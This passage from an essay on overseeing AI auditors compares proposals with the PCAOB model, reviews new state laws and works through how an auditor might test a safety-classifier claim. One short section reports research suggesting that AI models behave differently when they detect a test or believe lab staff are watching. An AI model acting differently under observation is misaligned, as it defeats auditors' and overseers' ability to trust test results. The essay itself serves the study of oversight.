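Some of the changes could strengthen oversight. In November the board created five specialist enforcement units, according to *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (Prickett, 2026). Logothetis also wants a permanent inspection programme for the auditors of brokerages. There is a good case for one, because inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026).

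The former board member had argued that the levy gave the PCAOB almost unlimited money, because the SEC kept approving larger budgets, which grew by 40% in total between 2022 and 2025. The cuts show that the SEC could control spending when it wanted to. A levy protects an overseer from Congress's yearly budget decisions and from auditors who might withhold money, but not from the agency that approves the levy. Under a hostile government, an AI overseer with the same structure might continue to exist legally, as the PCAOB has, but lose the staff and leaders who made it effective.

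### Proposals for an AI overseer

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) propose the least powerful body, a permanent board that would keep revising a common set of AI audit standards, with developers, auditors, regulators and the public all involved. They think one-off standards do harm, because inconsistent standards multiply and developers ignore them. They leave open whether the board should also accredit auditors.

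Raji and colleagues want a board that would set the scope and standards of audits and monitor the auditors. It could discipline auditors who broke the rules, and perhaps decide who could be trusted with access to a developer's systems.

Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, would add a legal requirement that companies be audited. They point out that New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools but does little to oversee the auditors. In their plan, a government agency would regularly review auditors' work for deficiencies and publish the results, as the PCAOB does. The agency could also suspend a company's liability after a failed audit while the company fixed its system. Companies would then have less reason to hide problems from auditors, but people harmed by the system in the meantime would bear their own losses.

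The proposal closest to the PCAOB is the "auditor of auditors" suggested by Brundage and colleagues. This non-profit body would set standards, accredit auditors and withdraw accreditation. It could fine auditors or refer them for prosecution after serious violations. To check quality, it could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first.

Repeating audits answers the complaint about box-ticking well, because it tests whether the auditor's conclusion was right. Independent engineers did something similar in the Gujarat pollution trial when they repeated readings. Repeating audits would be expensive for AI, and developers would have to show their most sensitive information to another outside team. The second auditor would also need the same version of the model, which the developer might have replaced. Even so, an overseer could repeat a few audits chosen at random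 and inspect the paperwork for the rest.

Brundage and colleagues want funding from several sources, and salaries above government levels to compete for scarce experts. A non-profit can offer such salaries, but the agency that supervises it can cut them, as recently happened at the PCAOB.

Their plan for controlling the overseer departs further from the American model. Governments would give final approval to its standards, and several governments could appoint and remove its board members. People from outside the AI and auditing industries would hold a significant share of the seats. This would make it harder for one government to do what the SEC did to the PCAOB. But given the Supreme Court's 2010 ruling, an American court might object to a body that fines American auditors while foreign governments choose some of its leaders. The body could instead write standards and accredit auditors,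 and leave punishment to national authorities.

Farley and Lansang see a related constitutional problem. They doubt the Supreme Court would accept a new agency as independent as the older federal commissions, so they suggest that an independent overseer may need to be part of an existing agency. Raji and colleagues are open to either a public agency or a separate public-interest institution.

### Licensing and accreditation

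An overseer also has to decide who may call themselves an auditor. Raji and colleagues distinguish licensing by a government from accreditation, which usually comes from a professional or other non-governmental body. They favour accreditation for AI, mainly because licensing tends to reduce the supply of a service, and demand for AI audits is likely to grow quickly. Governments also lack the expertise to do all the inspections themselves. The research they review gives little reason to expect strict licensing to improve quality, since several studies found that changing the licensing requirements for American accountants had no meaningful effect.

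The evidence for training is better. In one study, food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. Brundage and colleagues suggest a basic AI auditor's credential, with further endorsements in specialities such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. People without the credential could still do narrow technical work on an audit, so auditors could draw on university researchers.

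Accreditation also needs a way to remove bad auditors. The US Food and Drug Administration can withdraw an auditor's accreditation if it certifies a food supplier later linked to an outbreak of illness, or if it refuses to hand over its records. The records rule would be easy to copy for AI, but the outbreak rule would help less with rare disasters, because an auditor could do poor work for years before anything went wrong.

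### Government bodies as testers

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues argue in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) that governments should run the most safety-critical tests of AI models themselves. They compared nine American audit regimes in fields including aviation, telecommunications, finance and medical software. Public bodies did more of the work where failures could badly hurt outsiders, where risks were uncertain, and where checking was costly or involved sensitive information. For civil aircraft, public bodies help to design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only oversee the auditors.

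The paper likens tests that require access to a model's inner workings to the aircraft case. Private auditors under public oversight could handle tests that need only a model's outputs, and audits of security and company governance. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff, paid from public funds and industry fees.

The nine cases show how existing regimes divide the work, but Stein and colleagues did not measure how well those regimes perform. Public testing can also miss serious problems. For years, the US government's standards agency tested facial recognition systems without measuring whether they worked equally well for different groups. After outside researchers published their own audit, the agency measured this and found that some systems were as much as 100 times more likely to misidentify someone who was Asian or African American.

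I still find the case for some government testing persuasive, because an agency needs technical experts even if it only judges private auditors. Staff who test models themselves would be better able to repeat an auditor's work and notice when it was poor. A government could still cut their budget, as the SEC did with the PCAOB, so public testing works better alongside private audits than in place of them.

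### What lawmakers have done

Illinois became the first state to require third-party audits of frontier AI developers when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audit requirement begins in January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they comply with the Act.

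The law sets rules for the auditor's independence, experience and access, but gives the state few ways to inspect the auditor's work. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit reports. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue. Developers must keep the full reports for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so a future overseer could examine old audits if lawmakers gave it access.

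Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, presents the complaint that the statute describes "a profession that does not exist". *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems as a whole, gives this some support. Over half of the documents it examined did not specify a role for the auditor, and more than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. American accountants were already auditing many companies when Congress made audits compulsory, whereas Illinois has given AI auditors until 2028 to form a profession. A legal deadline may attract new firms, but without agreed criteria or an overseer they could compete by offering low prices and lenient audits.

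Other lawmakers have turned to IVOs, private verifiers that a government would license. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would report to federal overseers. According to Weil, Connecticut has gone furthest with IVOs. Its spring 2026 law lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five of them in a multi-year pilot. California's SB 813, which failed in the 2026 session, would have had the attorney general accredit IVOs. Under all three measures, developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers.

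Weil's objection that only a technically expert regulator could police lax IVOs applies to both states, because neither a consumer-protection department nor an attorney general's office is an obvious place to find people who can judge tests of frontier models. Lax IVOs would have posed a greater risk in California, where meeting an accredited body's standards would have shielded developers from liability. In Connecticut, certification helps a company in court but doesn't fully protect it, so a bad certificate does less damage. The department will also have at most five IVOs to oversee.

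## What the auditor checks against, and where AI differs from company accounts

A PCAOB inspector can fault an audit because written standards specify what the auditor should have done, and accounting rules specify what the company should have reported. An inspector of AI auditors would have much less to check against. Independence rules and a strong overseer don't solve this problem, because neither specifies how safe a model has to be.

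### What makes a financial opinion possible

When a company sells software on a three-year contract, accounting rules determine how much of the price it may count as income this year. Two accountants might disagree about a difficult case, but both would apply the same rules. In the US, a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes these rules. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) notes that a private board does the same job in Japan. The rules for AI therefore need not come from a legislature.

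Auditors set a materiality threshold, above which an error is large enough to matter to those who rely on the audit, rather than looking for every error. According to *Frontiers in FinTech* (2026), American standards tie this threshold to what users of the accounts need to know. If an auditor sets it at $5 million, a $200,000 mistake in the value of inventory will not usually affect the opinion, but an uncorrected $20 million mistake will.

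Auditors can't trace every transaction at a large company, so they also rely on its internal controls, such as a rule that the person who approves a payment cannot also send it. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes the chief executive and finance chief certify that they are responsible for these controls and have recently evaluated them. They must also tell the auditor and the audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers. Section 404 requires management to report on the controls every year and, at larger companies, requires the auditor to run its own tests of them. A single "material weakness", a flaw that could plausibly let a material error into the accounts, makes the auditor's opinion on the controls unfavourable even if the accounts are correct.

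The auditor's opinion on the accounts takes one of four standard forms: unqualified, qualified, adverse or a disclaimer. An adverse opinion means that the accounts are not fairly stated, and in a disclaimer the auditor explains why it cannot give an opinion. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, model AI audits on financial ones. They point out that shareholders know what each form means and can act on it, and that AI auditing has no widely adopted equivalent.

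### A safeguard claim, from evidence to opinion

Brundage and colleagues propose treating a system card as the equivalent of a financial statement, and a developer's safeguards and computing records as the equivalent of internal controls. An auditor would then check both whether the card is accurate and whether the safeguards work. A system card can be accurate even if the safeguards it describes are weak, just as a company's accounts can be accurate even if they show a loss. But system cards vary widely in what they cover, whereas accounting rules make different companies' accounts comparable.

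Suppose a developer writes in its system card that a classifier, a program that screens requests to the model, blocks at least 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks. The auditor first has to establish which versions of the model the claim covers, because the developer may also run versions without the classifier for a business partner or its own staff. The auditor also needs a definition of a harmful request, because security professionals ask many of the same questions as criminals.

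Next the auditor gathers evidence. Lam and colleagues describe two approaches. In direct assessment, the auditor runs the tests. In indirect verification, the developer runs them and the auditor checks the evidence, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. Here the auditor might send 1,000 harmful requests with the classifier on and then off. It would also confirm that customers use the version it tested, find out who can switch the classifier off, and check the logs to see whether anyone has. These checks resemble a section 404 test of controls.

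If six of the 1,000 requests get past the classifier, whether that supports the claim depends on who has the burden of proof. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, which starts with a presumption and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. If the auditor presumes that the claim is false, six misses are too many. A classifier that missed exactly 1% of requests would have six or fewer misses about 13% of the time by chance, and an auditor who accepts at most a 5% risk of passing a false claim could allow no more than four. If the auditor instead presumes that the claim is true, and accepts at most a 5% risk of rejecting a true claim, it could reject the claim only after at least 16 misses. With five to 15 misses, the verdict depends on the burden of proof, and AI auditors have no accepted rule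 for assigning it.

Deciding whether 99% is good enough is harder still. At a miss rate of 0.6%, an attacker who made 500 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failure and developers ban suspicious accounts, but an average rate is clearly a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do. A financial auditor would turn to materiality here. Brundage and colleagues report that organisations disagree about how much risk is acceptable and often don't state the pass mark. An AI auditor can report that the classifier stopped 994 requests out of 1,000, but has no shared standard for judging whether that is adequate.

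### Missing rules

The most common objection to comparing AI auditing with financial auditing is that AI auditing lacks accepted rules. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit, even as developers propose giving auditors more responsibility.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, the August 2026 review of audits of whole AI systems, shows little agreement on what such audits should check. The researchers reviewed 58 documents and found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities, from technical performance to trust. One audit listed 18 of these qualities. Most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor, and fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. One document described itself as an audit of systems for classifying skin cancer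 but measured only the underlying model.

These figures describe research more than current practice at frontier developers. The researchers searched for documents in November 2024 and found mostly proposals. They also included only audits that examined how the parts of a system work together or fit their surroundings. Some variety is reasonable, since a hiring tool and a surgical robot can fail in very different ways. But it means that readers learn very little from hearing only that a system has passed an "AI audit".

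Auditing can begin before the rules are complete. American accountants audited companies for decades before the McKesson & Robbins fraud led to formal auditing standards. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check a developer against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The EU is using codes of practice while its standards bodies finish their work, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). But a developer whose policies promise little is hard to fault for breaking them, so outside standards matter most for the least careful companies.

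A poor standard can also make weak audits look credible. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines a standard for auditing software that forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA evidence, along with five published audit reports. The standard left key concepts undefined and used vague language, so auditors could comply with it and still miss its aims. An AI standard written in a hurry could have the same fault. That is a good reason to keep revising it, as the standards board proposed by Manheim and colleagues would do.

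### Systems that keep changing

A yearly audit suits company accounts because the transactions of a finished year don't change. An AI developer can alter a model's instructions, filters or access to other software at any time. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

One remedy is to audit the developer's controls instead of every output. Similarly, according to Mökander, financial auditors began in the 1980s to assess the processes that create risk as well as past transactions. An AI auditor could check whether the developer repeats its safety tests after each change and whether the person responsible for safety can actually stop a release.

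Lam and colleagues favour indirect verification partly because some companies use hundreds of algorithms, and partly because they think auditors are badly placed to judge their own tests impartially. They accept that direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping. They also work for a company that sells audits of the kind they describe. Checking controls has a further weakness in AI, because a developer can follow a careful procedure and still release a dangerous model if nobody knows how to test for the danger.

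The other remedy is to let findings expire. Brundage and colleagues would tie each finding to stated conditions, such as a particular model version and safety configuration, and downgrade it automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would review a company's governance once or twice a year, and again after major releases or serious incidents. Automated monitoring would track the parts that change fastest. Aviation already has a similar rule: an organisation that no longer meets the requirements after a change must seek an amendment to its certificate.

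This again requires someone to set a materiality threshold for how large a change must be to cancel a finding. Findings will almost never be valid if every small update counts, but letting the developer decide which updates count would give it control over when its own audit expires.

### Future and rare harms

Cen and Alur class the examination of financial records as retrospective. Many AI audits are prospective, because they assess how a system would behave in situations that have not yet occurred. Financial auditors also judge forecasts, such as how many customers will fail to pay and whether the company can survive another year, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. But they can compare those forecasts with a long record of unpaid debts and bankruptcies, while AI auditors have no comparable record of AI-assisted pandemics.

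More testing helps only up to a point. If a system passes 3,000 representative tests without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. At that rate, a system used a million times a day could still fail 1,000 of those times. For catastrophic harms, even one failure in a million uses could be too many.

Safety engineers deal with rare disasters by studying near misses and writing "safety cases", which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. An auditor can test the assumptions in such an argument one at a time. METR took a step in this direction when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex-Max and projected how capable OpenAI's models would become, based on the company's private statements about its plans. With evidence like this, an auditor can judge whether a developer's reasoning is sound, but can't promise that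 no disaster will follow.

Auditing an AI model is also difficult because the model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, whereas a ledger stays the same when an auditor opens it.

Krywko reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found that models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were talking to AI lab employees, though the effects were small on average. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, recommends sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't think it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that such samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. The samples could still show whether test results hold in ordinary use, so auditors have good reason to collect them alongside their tests.

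### Who can put pressure on the developer

Investors want accurate accounts because their own money is at risk, and they can sell their shares if they distrust the accounts. With legally required AI audits, Mökander argues, policymakers press for them partly to maintain their own political legitimacy. The people harmed by AI may have no way to put pressure on the developer. For example, someone whose hospital shuts down after an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model.

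Brundage and colleagues reply that business customers, insurers and government buyers would demand audits and reward developers that pass them. This is convincing for harms that customers suffer themselves, such as faulty code or leaked data, but less so for biological weapons, because a bank choosing a model has little commercial reason to pay more for one that is less useful to terrorists. For harms to outsiders, most of the pressure will have to come from legal requirements or liability.

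### Fraud, expectations and ritual

Other problems with AI audits are familiar from finance. Auditors are better at finding mistakes than deliberate fraud, because a dishonest company can arrange what they see, as the president of McKesson & Robbins did. An AI developer could show an auditor its safest model and conceal a training run, or report only favourable test results.

The gap between what the public expects and what reasonable assurance means could be wider in AI, where the word "audit" has no settled meaning. According to Lam and colleagues, an employer complies with New York City's law on automated hiring tools if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The tool does not have to pass the audit, but a job applicant who hears that it has had one could easily assume that it passed.

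Michael Power goes further, criticizing audits as rituals that mainly produce comfort. Lam and colleagues draw on another of his ideas, the "regress of mistrust". If outsiders cannot see how an auditor works, they have to trust the auditor instead of the company, and then they want someone to check the auditor. The PCAOB exists to do this, and the doubts about its 2025 inspection results show that people can mistrust the auditor's checker too. Lam and colleagues propose publishing the criteria and at least some of the results, so that readers can judge an audit for themselves.

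An audit is less likely to become a ritual when the company can really fail it. Mökander contrasts commercial audits with the "audit studies" of social scientists, which often aim to expose injustice. In one, researchers answered job advertisements with similar résumés under different names, and the résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get callbacks. The employers had no say in the design. AI auditors can run some tests without giving the company a say, but they also need confidential records and help from staff. Power recognised that auditors must be independent, yet work best when the company cooperates.

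### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose labelling each audit with an AI Assurance Level (AAL) to show how strong a conclusion it can support. At higher levels, the auditor sees more information and relies less on trust. The costs are the researchers' own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
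| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system, with a few internal documents | Most of the company's statements are true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Key systems, safety records and staff interviews | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data, relevant staff and decisions | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
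| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Nobody has found a completely new way to cheat |

AAL-2 corresponds to the reasonable assurance that a financial audit provides. Some standards in other fields would not count AAL-1 work as an audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties, where each side has to assume the other may cheat.

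In the cyberattack example, an AAL-1 auditor could report how the classifier performed over a few weeks of tests. An AAL-2 auditor could also confirm that customers were using the tested version, and could ask staff how they decide when to switch the classifier off. Krywko quotes Chiodo as saying that auditors "need access to people, primarily", because a million documents can be as useless as none. But if the developer had hidden a second model with no classifier, the auditor would probably need AAL-3 access to find it.

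The levels therefore deal with fraud mostly by making clear that current audits may miss it. They could narrow the expectations gap if readers learn what the labels mean, but a label describes how thoroughly the auditor looked, so a developer could advertise an AAL-2 audit even if it found serious problems. The levels also don't provide the missing threshold, so even an AAL-4 auditor who knew exactly how often the classifier failed would have no agreed standard for deciding whether that was too often.
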